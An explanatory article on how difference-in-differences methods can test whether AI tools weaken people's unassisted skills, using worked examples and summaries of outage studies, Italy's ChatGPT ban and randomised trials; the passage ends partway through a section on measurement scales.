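# Difference-in-Differences Tests of Whether AI Tools Weaken People's Unassisted Skills

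## Why compare people before and after an AI tool arrives

Difference-in-differences is a statistical method for estimating an event's effect on the people it reached. Researchers measure those people and a comparison group before and after the event, then subtract the comparison group's change from the affected group's change. Economists have long used the method to study training schemes and wage laws. Researchers now also use it to ask whether people who work or study with AI tools become worse at doing the same tasks without them.

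A hospital, firm or school that brings in an AI tool usually learns quite soon how well its people work with it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial in which radiologists who read screening mammograms with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 per 1,000 under standard double reading, while the reading workload fell by 44 per cent. These figures measure assisted performance, which is how well the person and the tool do the task together. The hospital would need a separate measurement to know unassisted performance, which is how well a person does the task when the tool is not available.

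People sometimes lose access to AI tools. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down at once on the morning of 3 September 2026, according to *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026). Some of Grok's services were disrupted for about three and a half hours, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports a count by the measurement firm Ookla of days when users of an AI service filed more than ten times the usual number of problem reports. Across four services, Ookla found 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude alone accounted for 39 of the 51, and part of the rise may come from growth in the number of users, since more users file more reports. Schools also remove access on purpose when they hold exams without AI.

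### Lost skill, unacquired skill and lower effort

People can do poorly without an AI tool for quite different reasons. One is deskilling in the strict sense, the loss of a skill they once had. Suppose Marta, a radiologist who has read mammograms for fifteen years, finds 8 of 10 faint tumours in a yearly test before her hospital buys detection software. After three years of looking where the software points, she finds 6 with it switched off, on a quiet day and trying hard. *AI as Teammate* (2026), an article on medical training, similarly defines deskilling as the wasting of a skill the learner once possessed, through long disuse while AI does the work. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a real case from before generative AI, in which a group of accountants relied on an automated accounting system for more than a decade and, when it was no longer available, had forgotten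 how to do several routine tasks.

Jonas, a programmer, joined his firm last year and has used a coding assistant since his first day. He cannot find the fault in a short program without it, but this is not a decline, because he never developed the skill. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist whom Lenharo interviewed, describes people in this position as "borrowing skills from the AI" without developing their own.

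Priya answers customers' questions for an insurance company with the help of an AI assistant. When the assistant fails, she passes the awkward cases to a supervisor and leaves others until it comes back. She knows the company's products as well as she ever did, but she is putting less effort into the work that day. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a sign of this in a randomised trial. People who had just lost an AI assistant skipped 20 per cent of the test problems, against 11 per cent among people who had never had one, although there was no penalty for a wrong answer. When they repeated the trial with a cleaner design, the figures were 10 and 7 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

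One unassisted test score is not enough to distinguish these three people. Marta's loss shows in a comparison with her earlier scores. Jonas has no earlier scores, so his employer would have to compare him with programmers who started the same job before the assistant existed. Priya's problem would show more in the cases she passed on than in the cases she got wrong, and it might disappear when something depended on the result. The distinction also affects the remedy, because practice should restore much of Marta's skill, while Jonas never developed the skill and needs to be taught.

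### What would have happened without the tool

Marta's drop from 8 to 6 does not by itself show that the software caused it. She is three years older, the hospital may have changed its scanners, and this year's test images may have been harder. The effect of the software is the gap between what Marta can do now and what she could do now if the hospital had never bought it. Researchers call that imagined situation the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it for Marta, so researchers have to estimate it using other people.

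The exposed group is the people the tool reached, and the comparison group is the people it reached less or not at all. Economists also call the exposed group the "treated", a term from medical trials. They usually estimate the average effect on the treated, which is the actual outcome minus the counterfactual one, averaged over everyone who received the tool. This average may not apply to people who didn't receive it. For example, if the first hospitals to buy detection software were ones where it suited the work unusually well, the effect there could be a poor guide to the effect elsewhere.

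Researchers also have to decide what to average over. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, illustrate this with the American states that expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, in 2014. California was 4.5 per cent of those states but held 27.7 per cent of their adults aged 20 to 64, so the average effect across states can differ from the average effect across adults. A hospital group with one very large hospital must likewise choose between averaging over hospitals and averaging over doctors when it asks whether its doctors have become worse.

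### Two sites and four averages

In this invented example, Priya's company has a northern and a southern site, and only the northern site gets an AI assistant in January. For one hour each month, all agents at both sites work without AI, and the company records how many of every 100 customer cases they solve. The northern agents have always been more experienced. In spring, the company launches a complicated new policy, and cases become harder at both sites.

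| Cases solved per 100, without AI help | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern site (assistant from January) | 80 | 70 | −10 |
| Southern site (no assistant) | 70 | 66 | −4 |
| Northern minus southern | +10 | +4 | −6 |

Comparing users with non-users only after the assistant arrived mixes the tool's effect with an old difference in experience. The northern agents, who use the assistant, solve 4 more cases than non-users even with it off, which could suggest that it improved their skills, but they were 10 ahead before it came. Looking only at how the northern agents changed is also misleading, because some of their drop of 10 came from the new policy, which made the work harder for everybody.

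Subtracting the southern site's change from the northern site's addresses both mistakes. This method compares each site's "after" figure with its own "before" figure, so any constant difference between the sites drops out. The new policy affected both sites, so the southern site's loss of 4 cases is an estimate of the policy's effect in the north. Without the assistant, the northern agents would therefore have solved an estimated 80 − 4 = 76 cases. They solved 70, so the estimated effect of the assistant on their unassisted performance is −6. This estimate is right only if the northern agents would also have declined by 4 without the assistant, which economists call the parallel trends assumption.

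Even if the −6 is correct, we can't tell from it which of the three explanations holds, because it is an average over agents who forgot things, agents who never learned them and agents who did not try very hard during the hour without help.

### The same people, or new people each time

Part of that ambiguity depends on whom the company measured. If the 80 and the 70 come from the same forty agents, the company has panel data, which follow the same people over time, and it can see whether individuals became worse. If agents come and go, it may have only repeated cross-sections, which sample whoever is on the payroll at each date. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) sets out the method for panel data and notes that it can also be used with repeated cross-sections. But the two kinds of data are useful for different questions about skill. A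 school that tests its fifteen-year-olds every May, for example, has different pupils each year. A falling average may mean that pupils now learn less or that the school has a different intake, but it cannot show that any pupil lost a skill.

The word "cohort" causes similar trouble because researchers use it in two ways. An entry cohort is people who started a job, a course or a platform in the same period, while an adoption cohort is people who first used the tool in the same period. An agent who joined the company in 2019 and first opened the assistant in March 2025 belongs to the 2019 entry cohort and the March 2025 adoption cohort. Econometricians mostly group people or places by adoption, as Roth and colleagues do when they group American states by the year each first expanded Medicaid. Educational researchers more often mean the year of entry. A table of results "by cohort" may therefore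 compare newer with older staff, or early with late users of the tool, and a reader who confuses the two will draw the wrong conclusion about which group is losing skills.

### From job training to school building

Baker and colleagues trace difference-in-differences to the physician Ignaz Semmelweis in the 1840s and to John Snow's work on cholera, published in 1855. They also cite a count in which 17 per cent of the empirical articles in five leading economics journals mentioned the method in 2018.

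Economists came to the method through studies of job training. In 1972 Orley Ashenfelter began directing an office at the US Department of Labor that studied whether government training programmes raised participants' incomes. Ashenfelter (2014), in *The Early History of Program Evaluation and the Department of Labor*, recalls that the office linked programme files to quarterly Social Security earnings to follow each trainee over the years. Trainees earned less than a random sample of workers both before and after the course. Comparing the two groups directly would have made the training look harmful, so the office compared each trainee's earnings before and after the course and used the other workers to account for changes in the wider labour market. Ashenfelter adds that the method appealed to him partly because officials could follow it with little explanation.

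People often enter job training at a low point, for instance after losing a job, and many would have recovered somewhat without any course. *Methods Used to Evaluate Employment and Training Programs in the Past* identifies this as a built-in bias that makes programs look more effective in simple before-and-after evaluations. Adding a comparison group does not remove the bias if that group had no such low point. Ashenfelter found that trainees' earnings dropped sharply just before they entered, so the estimated effect of training changed with the months he chose as "before". Ashenfelter and Card, in *Using the Longitudinal Structure of Earnings*, later found that trainees' earnings differed from other people's in permanent, temporary and trend-like ways. Difference-in-differences reliably removes only the permanent differences. The same problem arises when a worker first turns to an AI tool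 during a bad month.

David Card and Alan Krueger used difference-in-differences in 1994 to study a rise in New Jersey's minimum wage, with fast-food restaurants in neighbouring eastern Pennsylvania as the comparison. *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* (2025) reproduces their figures. Before the rise, the average New Jersey restaurant had 2.89 fewer full-time-equivalent workers than the average Pennsylvania one. Seven to eight months afterwards it had 0.14 fewer, which gives an estimated gain of 2.75 workers per restaurant. The same paper points out that if the New Jersey law also affected restaurants across the border, employment could have fallen in both states, and the estimate would still be positive if it fell further in Pennsylvania.

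Duflo, in *Schooling and Labor Market Consequences of School Construction in Indonesia*, studied a programme that built more than 61,000 primary schools between 1973 and 1979. She had no measurements of the same people at two dates, so she compared age groups in a 1995 survey of adult men. Men who were 12 to 17 in 1974 had been too old to benefit, while men who were 2 to 6 had the new schools throughout their primary years. The younger group averaged 0.47 more years of schooling than the older group in regions that received many schools, and 0.36 more in regions that received few. The difference of about 0.12 years was too small to rule out chance in this simple comparison, though her fuller estimates, which used the number of schools built in each district, were more precise. Roodman, in a comment under the same title dated October 2025, corrected errors in the data and found that her headline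 estimates generally did not hold up after the revisions. The design remains useful for studying AI and schooling, because pupils who left school before chatbots arrived can serve as the older group.

### Why short experiments leave room for the method

Ashenfelter concluded that only random assignment would solve the problem of the low point before entry. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, strengthened Ashenfelter's case by taking an employment programme that had run as a true experiment and estimating its effect as economists would have done without random assignment. Many of their procedures failed to reproduce the experimental result. A good experiment, where one exists, therefore deserves more trust than a difference-in-differences estimate.

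The experiments on AI and skill are good at isolating a cause, but they are short. Liu and colleagues' sessions lasted 10 to 15 minutes. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for help with logic puzzles did worse once the help stopped, but the study used a simulated assistant and tested short-term skill at one kind of task. Such trials can detect lower effort and missed learning within an hour. A skill like Marta's, built over fifteen years, may take much longer to fade, and the accountants whose skills faded had used their system for more than ten years.

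There is little evidence from ordinary workplaces. Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 for studies of doctors' diagnostic work and found only one that directly measured unassisted performance after routine use of AI, a before-and-after study of colonoscopy without a comparison group. For work in general, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists only that contested study, a precedent from aviation, and some small or correlational findings. An experiment would require a hospital to keep a useful tool from randomly chosen doctors for years, which few hospitals would agree to do. But hospitals and firms often introduce tools at one site before another and keep records of the work at both. Researchers can use those records to compare how work changed at the site that got the tool with how it changed at the site still without it, though the comparison group isn't chosen at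 random.

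## Measuring performance with the tool taken away

To measure unassisted performance, researchers need times when the tool is unavailable, and they need to know that nothing else about those times distorts the result.

### What makes a measurement unassisted

Switching the tool off and measuring how far performance falls can overstate the loss of skill. Suppose the northern agents in Priya's company solve 88 of every 100 cases with the assistant and 70 without it. Most of that 18-case fall reflects how useful the assistant is, because the estimated loss in unassisted performance, from the comparison with the southern site, was only 6 cases.

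*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) proposes separate names for these quantities in research on people who check facts with AI. The "tool-removal cost" (18 here) is the difference the tool makes during the test, among people with the same history of using it. The "epistemic transfer effect" (−6 here) is the difference earlier use makes on a later test without the tool, compared with a stated alternative. The choice of alternative can change the result. A pupil who practises algebra with a chatbot may learn more than one who doesn't practise but less than one who does the same exercises alone.

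An outcome must meet several conditions to measure the −6. People must do the task itself, so an anatomy quiz cannot stand in for Marta's reading of mammograms. The items should be new to them but no harder than before, because familiar images test memory and lower scores on harder ones look like a loss of skill. The tool and any equivalent must be absent, so blocking ChatGPT in an office is not enough if staff have Claude on their phones. Trattner adds that researchers should state which other aids remain, since a closed-book test and a test with web search measure different abilities.

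Enough time must also pass between the last use of the tool and the test. A test given minutes later may reflect surprise, tiredness or an answer still fresh in the mind. There is no standard interval. A week may be enough to show whether a student remembers a topic, but not whether a radiologist's skill is fading.

An unassisted test also measures skill poorly if people don't try. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports an experiment that paid participants for good answers to questions they had to answer without the AI assistant. In one, they had to explain the root cause of a problem to a boss who had not yet read their email about it. Payment reduces the concern about low effort, but the questions were about the case participants had just handled, so their answers depend on memory of that case as well as on skill.

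### Exams, contests and days without AI

A supervised exam comes close to meeting these conditions, but students can still break the rules. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, let some undergraduates study with AI and forbade it to others, then tested everyone without it while two proctors watched each room. On the test straight after the study period, the students who had studied with AI broke the rules more often, by 5.6 percentage points in the proctors' count and 9.6 points in the students' own later reports. The researchers estimate that rule-breaking accounts for about a fifth of the gain they measured on that test. A week later they found no violations. If exposure to a tool makes people more likely to use forbidden help, undetected use of that help will make the tool look better for skill than it is.

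The test can also feel stranger to one group than to the other. In the first experiment by Liu and colleagues, people solved fraction problems with or without an AI assistant in a side panel, and then everyone solved three more without it. Only the AI group saw a panel vanish. That group solved 57 per cent of the test problems, against 74 per cent in the control group. The researchers had also excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. Weaker participants could pass this cutoff with the assistant's help, so more of them stayed in the AI group. The cutoff removed 43 of 163 people from the control group but only 6 of 191 from the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with a short test before anyone had AI, and gave the control group a panel that also disappeared. The AI group then solved 71 per cent of the test problems, against 77 per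 cent in the control group, a smaller gap but still unlikely to be due to chance.

Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, an open website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Some were on the rosters of the International Collegiate Programming Contest or the International Olympiad in Informatics, whose finals ban AI and are supervised in person. Yao could not see who used AI, so looked for likely traces of it in users' practice, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick retries. Among users on neither roster, those with stronger traces tended to have slower growth in their Codeforces ratings. Among users who joined in the AI era and reached the collegiate contest, those whose practice shifted more towards the same pattern tended to have higher team scores.

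Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds, which also forbid AI, admit people who use AI to help them practise and screen out those who have it solve the practice problems for them. If so, contest scores could hold steady while ordinary users' skills declined, because people whose skills suffered would never reach the contest. The traces of AI use are also ambiguous, since programmers who are improving also solve more problems at the first attempt. Codeforces contests are unsupervised, so ratings there may reflect hidden help.

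A hospital or firm can instead schedule days when staff work without the tool, much as endoscopists in Poland did some colonoscopies without AI after their centres had adopted it. Staff then do their normal jobs on real cases, and managers can pick the days at random. But staff who know that the tool will be off on Thursday may take extra care that day or move a difficult case to Friday.

### What happened to support agents during outages

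An outage is a useful test of people doing ordinary work because nobody can prepare for it. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer support agents for a large software firm. The firm gave them an assistant, built on a model from OpenAI's GPT family, that reads the conversation with a customer and suggests replies, which agents may send, edit or ignore. Agents resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour with the assistant, which measures their assisted performance.

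The company that supplied the assistant wrote reports on the tool's most serious failures, and the researchers used these to find periods when a large share of chats went without suggestions. That share is normally 30 to 40 per cent, because the assistant does not respond to every message. On the morning of 10 September 2020, for example, it rose to almost 100 per cent after an engineer's load test crashed the system. The researchers then compared the length of chats during outages with the length of chats before the agents had the assistant.

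When the assistant was working, chats became 10 to 15 per cent shorter almost as soon as agents received it. During outages, when agents saw no suggestions, they were not much faster after one month with the assistant than before they got it, but they were faster after three months. Agents who had followed the suggestions closely in their first month sped up a good deal during outages, while those who had often ignored them did not speed up.

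Brynjolfsson and colleagues read this as learning, because the benefit grew with exposure and appeared among the agents who had tried the suggestions. Agents should have returned to their old speed if the assistant had only been doing part of their work, and become slower than that if it had eroded their skills. An agent who sends a suggested reply she would not have written herself sees how the customer reacts, and may use it again when the assistant is down.

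There are reasons to be careful with this reading. Chats during outages were 15 to 25 per cent shorter than before adoption, a larger improvement than when the assistant was working. It is hard to see why agents would improve more with the assistant switched off. The researchers note that the estimates are noisy, and that outages are rare and may coincide with different kinds of chat. If an outage happened on a morning of simple password questions, the easy questions alone would make agents look skilled. Some agents may also have kept receiving suggestions during an outage, because a crash could affect only those who logged in after it.

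The researchers knew how long each chat took but not whether it solved the customer's problem, so an agent who passed awkward cases to a supervisor during an outage could have shorter chats without being more skilled. Agents with three months' exposure had received the assistant early and stayed in the job, and the assistant itself affected who stayed. Agents also chose whether to follow its suggestions, so those who followed them closely may have been quick learners anyway. The study is good evidence against a large, early loss of speed at this firm. It is weaker evidence that agents learned lasting skills, and it could not show whether they became worse at hard cases.

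### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in the country over privacy concerns, and it lifted the block late that month. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used the ban for a difference-in-differences study of losing the tool. They studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared the change in Italians' activity with the change among users in Austria, France and Spain. They compared Monday to Thursday in the week before the ban with the same days in the week after, which left out Good Friday.

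The researchers found no clear change in the amount of work done by Italian users as a whole. Among people with accounts opened in 2017 or later, the chance of productive activity on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points, against an average of 23 per cent. Project owners also accepted more of this group's proposed code changes. People with older accounts closed slightly fewer issues (reported faults and requests). When the researchers reran the analysis as if the ban had come a week earlier, or in the week before Easter 2022, they found no similar pattern.

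The gain measured among beginners after Italy banned ChatGPT does not prove that they work better without it, because many of them may still have had access. In the days after the ban, Italian searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, jumped, as did use of Tor, a network that conceals where a connection comes from. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and the chatbots Claude and Bard remained legal. Kreitmeir and Raschky argue that their estimates are a lower bound because the effect would have been larger if everyone had obeyed the ban. That holds if the people who evaded the ban would have responded to it as others did. But programmers who depended most on ChatGPT had the most reason to evade the ban, so the measured gain may come largely from people who hardly needed ChatGPT.

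Even with a perfectly enforced ban, the study could not have measured deskilling, because programmers in all four countries had been able to use ChatGPT for the same four months. Those outside Italy still could, so the comparison estimates how having the tool that week affected people's output, which is Trattner's removal cost. To estimate how four months of use had affected their skills, the researchers would have needed similar programmers who had never had access to it. Output on GitHub is also a loose measure of skill, because people choose what to work on each day, although the researchers found little sign that newer users had switched to easier tasks.

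### Randomised trials of people after AI use

In a randomised trial, researchers decide who gets the tool, how long they use it and when it is taken away. Several trials have found that people who lose the tool then do worse than people who never had it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. The trial covered about fifty classes and four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised with a chat interface similar to ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints designed with teachers, and some with only their usual materials. According to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems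 correctly than the control group but scored 17 per cent worse on a test without it. Pupils with the hint-giving version solved 127 per cent more practice problems and did about as well as the control group on the test.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar loss among programmers. They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to build two features with a Python library that was new to them, and gave half an AI assistant. According to the AI company Anthropic's account of the trial, the assisted group averaged 50 per cent on a quiz straight afterwards, and the other group averaged 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. The assisted group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

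Consultants in another trial did much better with the tool but seem to have kept none of that gain. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave Boston Consulting Group staff data science tasks outside their usual skills. One group got ChatGPT and training in its use, and the other got training in public resources such as the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. The trial involved 986 consultants, but only 487 handed in work for the tasks, and the paper's abstract counts 573. The ChatGPT group scored 49, 20 and 17 percentage points higher on the coding, statistics and prediction tasks. The researchers found no evidence that this group did better on technical questions answered afterwards without ChatGPT. So many people dropped out that the two groups may no longer have been alike by the end.

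Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On the test that followed, students who had been allowed to use AI got 7.2 percentage points more questions right than the others, who averaged 56 per cent. That gain is 0.28 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile. A week later the gain was 0.21 standard deviations, but a gap at least that large would appear in about 7 of 100 such trials even if AI made no difference. In the July 2026 version of their paper, the immediate gain was 0.27 standard deviations and more of it lasted.

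These trials mostly measure whether people acquire a skill. The Turkish pupils, the engineers, the consultants and the undergraduates were working on something new to them, as Jonas was when he joined his firm. The adults in Liu and colleagues' trials already knew fractions and would not have forgotten how to subtract them in fifteen minutes. Their drop more likely reflects lower effort, or that the control group was better warmed up after solving a dozen problems unaided.

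### Why the trials disagree

The harmful results are prominent but not typical. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other trials that gave learners an AI tool and then tested them without it, and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. Many of those trials used specially designed tutors, so the average may not apply to someone who uses an ordinary chatbot to finish an assignment.

How people use the tool explains part of the disagreement. The best evidence comes from trials in which researchers steered randomly chosen learners towards using the same AI for explanations or hints. Contractor and Reyes list six such trials, including the one in Turkey. In four, the steered learners did better on later tests without AI, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the other two, there was no clear difference.

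Researchers have also compared people who chose different ways of using the tool, but these comparisons are much weaker evidence. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who had mostly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the test problems, and people who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. But people who had the assistant and did not use it solved 89 per cent, compared with 77 per cent in the control group, which had no assistant. The unused assistant probably did not improve their skills. More likely, people who were already good at fractions saw no need for help, and those who asked for hints may also have been better at fractions to begin with than those who asked for answers. Shen and Tamkin found that engineers who generated code and then asked questions about it averaged 86 per cent on the quiz, but there were only two of them.

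Contractor and Reyes gave both groups 35 minutes, and the students with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. Students at home can spend the time AI saves on something other than studying, so they could learn more per hour of study but less overall.

The other question is how long people use the tool before the test. Most of the trials lasted minutes or hours and tested people the same day. A longer trial, registered with the AEA RCT Registry as *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, planned for lawyers to draft and criticise patents with and without AI, and to do so again three months later. Independent raters would judge the work without knowing which group produced it. According to Yao's summary of the results, senior lawyers who had used the tool did better than the control group on a later task without AI. Junior lawyers did no better on average,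 but more of them did either well or badly than in the control group. The senior lawyers are the closest match to Marta in these trials, and they had improved after three months.

### Why homework and grades cannot answer the question

Homework scores, finished projects and course grades may not show how well people work without AI, though researchers often have far more data on assisted work than on unassisted work. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that records of AI use contain tasks and outputs but not whether users are becoming more able to do the tasks alone. Assisted performance and unassisted skill can move in opposite directions. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, about seven students had AI do the work for them. Graders rated their essays 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's, but a week later, without AI, they wrote slightly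 worse essays than the control group. Something similar may be happening on a larger scale in mathematics courses. After ChatGPT's release, scores on problems that AI solves easily fell in supervised settings and appeared to rise in unsupervised ones, according to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026).

Difference-in-differences does not solve this problem, because subtracting a comparison group's change leaves the tool's own contribution in the result. Suppose Priya's company had counted ordinary cases instead of using the monthly hour without AI. The northern agents would have gone from 80 cases solved before the assistant to 88 with it, while the southern agents fell from 70 to 66. The estimated effect, 8 − (−4) = +12, correctly measures what the assistant did for the company's output. It combines the 18 extra cases that the assistant provides on the day with the loss of 6 that the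 agents can no longer solve by themselves. Averaging the assisted and unassisted results would give +3, making a loss of skill look like a small gain. A course grade that gives equal weight to homework and supervised exams mixes the two kinds of measurement in the same way.

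## The difference-in-differences calculation and what it assumes

Even with a good unassisted test, the comparison depends on a score that nobody observed, which is the score AI users would have gotten on that test if they had not used AI tools beforehand. Some algebra shows where that score enters the calculation and what researchers have to assume about it.

### From four averages to one effect

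Suppose an accounting firm has two offices. Every December the junior accountants at both offices take a test, marked out of 100, in which they look for errors in a set of accounts without any AI. In January one office starts using an AI tool, and the other carries on as before. By the next December the average score has fallen from 70 to 66 at the adopting office and from 64 to 63 at the comparison office. The same people took both tests.

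Call the adopting office's averages A₁ (before) and A₂ (after), and the comparison office's C₁ and C₂. The estimate is the adopters' change minus the others' change:

Estimate = (A₂ − A₁) − (C₂ − C₁) = (66 − 70) − (63 − 64) = −3

Let U be the counterfactual, the average the adopting office would have scored in the second December without the tool, so that the effect on the treated is A₂ − U. Subtracting U and adding it back leaves the estimate unchanged:

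Estimate = (A₂ − U) + [(U − A₁) − (C₂ − C₁)]

The term before the plus sign is the effect on the treated. The term in square brackets is the change the adopters would have had without the tool, minus the change the comparison office had without it. Parallel trends is the assumption that this difference is zero. If it is, the adopters would have lost 1 point without the tool, as the comparison office did, so U is 69 and the tool lowered their score by 3 points.

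Suppose the adopters would have lost 3 points anyway, because the manager who trained them retired that spring. Then U is 67 and the true effect is 66 − 67 = −1. The gap between the untreated changes is −3 − (−1) = −2, and the estimate is the sum of the effect and this gap, −3. If the adopters would have lost 5 points anyway, U would be 65, and the tool would have helped them by 1 point. The four averages are the same in all these cases, so we cannot tell from them which one is true.

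Roth and colleagues write the parallel trends assumption as E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | D = 1] = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | D = 0]. E means an average, Y₁ and Y₂ are outcomes before and after adoption, (0) means "without the tool", and D is 1 for adopters and 0 for the comparison group.

### What parallel trends allows

The adopting office was 6 points ahead before the tool arrived, and the parallel trends assumption is that it would have stayed 6 points ahead without the tool. Renson and Westreich (2025), in *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?*, describe this as assuming that the bias in a simple comparison of the groups stays the same size over time. Parallel trends can hold even when that bias is large. In one of their examples, the treated group would have had a 40 per cent risk without treatment, against 10 per cent in the other group, and parallel trends holds if the earlier risks were 35 and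 5 per cent.

Roth and colleagues give a simple model in which parallel trends holds. Each person's score without the tool is the sum of a fixed personal level, a shift that is the same for everyone in a given period, and a personal fluctuation that is unrelated, on average, to whether the person adopts. Adopters can start out better or worse than others, but without the tool their scores must change by the same amount on average. An office that buys a tool because its accountants have just had an unusually bad year breaks this condition, as Ashenfelter's trainees did. Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, prove that if researchers assume nothing about how people choose to adopt, parallel trends is guaranteed only if everyone's score without the tool would have changed by the same amount.

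Renson and Westreich object to the common description of difference-in-differences as a "quasi-experiment". Chance makes the winners and losers of a lottery comparable, but nothing in this method makes its groups comparable. They point out that in John Snow's cholera study, the two groups' death rates were already 14 and 8 per 1,000 before the water supply changed. Baker and colleagues add that when the timing of adoption is random, parallel trends holds but better estimators exist. The method is most useful where adoption was not random, so researchers need specific reasons to think the groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. For the two offices, those reasons might be that they serve similar clients and hire from the same universities.

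### When the tool changes the "before" score

The derivation also assumes that the tool had not affected A₁. An announcement can break this no-anticipation assumption. Suppose the firm announces the tool in October, two months before the first test. The junior accountants expect to have help soon, so they practise less and average 68 in December instead of 70. A year later they score 66, as before. The estimate becomes (66 − 68) − (63 − 64) = −1 instead of −3, because it misses the two points they lost before the first test. If they had instead practised harder to prove that they could manage without the tool, the estimate would overstate the damage.

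Baker and colleagues recommend counting treatment from the announcement if the announcement itself affects outcomes. In this example, the firm would need a test from before October.

Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, argue that the usual formal version of the assumption misses this problem. It states that treatment at the later date has no effect on the earlier outcome, which is true of any treatment because causes come before their effects. The assumption therefore holds even though the plan lowered the accountants' scores. They also show that anticipation does not always make the calculation wrong, since it may correctly answer a different question. Suppose that if the firm had announced the tool and then cancelled it, the accountants would have slipped from 68 to 67. Compared with that, the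 tool's arrival lowered scores by 1 point, which is what the estimate measures. If nobody had mentioned a tool that year, they would have scored 69, so the decision to buy it lowered scores by 3 points, and that is the effect a firm needs to know when deciding whether to buy the tool.

### When the tool reaches the comparison group

The comparison office's change stands in for a change without the tool, so the tool must not affect that office. Econometricians treat this as part of the "stable unit treatment value assumption", under which one person's outcome does not depend on whether somebody else is treated. If trends are otherwise parallel, a spillover enters the result with its sign reversed:

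Estimate = effect on the adopters − effect on the comparison group

Suppose accountants in the comparison office borrowed the tool from colleagues, and this caused their whole 1-point loss. Without the borrowing they would have stayed at 64, so the adopters would have stayed at 70 without the tool. The true effect on the adopters is then −4, and the estimate of −3 understates the harm. The estimate can also overstate the harm. If the adopting office sent its difficult cases to the comparison office, the extra practice might have kept the score there 1 point higher than the 62 it would otherwise have fallen to. The true effect on the adopters is then −2.

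Real studies face subtler versions of this problem. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, studied a compulsory first-year economics course at a British university. The course was taught in two halves, microeconomics and macroeconomics, and a single exam gave 50 marks to each. In 2024/25 the macroeconomics half came with podcasts, question sheets and study guides that an AI model had generated from the course documents and a tutor had checked. The microeconomics half had no similar materials, and neither half had them the year before. Marks in the macroeconomics half were 2.34 higher than parallel trends would predict.

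The comparison group is the same students' marks in microeconomics, the other half of the course. Students revise for both halves at once, so they may have moved hours from microeconomics to macroeconomics because macroeconomics had the new materials. If that raised the macroeconomics mark by a point and lowered the microeconomics mark by a point, the estimate would be +2 even though the students had learned no more in total. Dang and Nguyen consider this a more serious threat than having different students take the course each year.

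### When the test changes

A harder test in the second year distorts the estimate only if it lowers one group's scores more than the other's. If only the adopting office moves its test from paper to screen, and reading on screen lowers scores by 2 points, that drop will look like a loss of skill. Everyday work records can also mislead, because a tool can change which work people do alone. If staff start using AI for routine files and do only the difficult ones themselves, their success rate on unassisted files will fall even if they are just as skilled as before.

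Dang and Nguyen faced this problem too. If the 2025 exam had made macroeconomics easier relative to microeconomics, the materials would have seemed to work even if they did not. But the same examiner had written the 2025 paper alongside the previous year's, to the same specification, for a resit that no one ended up taking. The relative difficulty of the two halves was therefore fixed before the AI materials existed. This makes it less likely that the examiner adjusted the later paper to the new materials, though it does not prove that the two papers were equally hard.

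### Points, percentages and odds

Whether trends are parallel also depends on the scale researchers use. Suppose radiologists at two hospitals take a yearly test in which they look for 100 faint tumours without software. Those at the hospital that adopts detection software find 40 before it arrives and 36 afterwards. Those at the other hospital find 20 and then 17. In points, the adopters lost 4 and the others lost 3, so the software looks harmful by 1 point. In proportions, the adopters lost 10 per cent of their earlier score and the others lost 15 per cent, so the software looks helpful.

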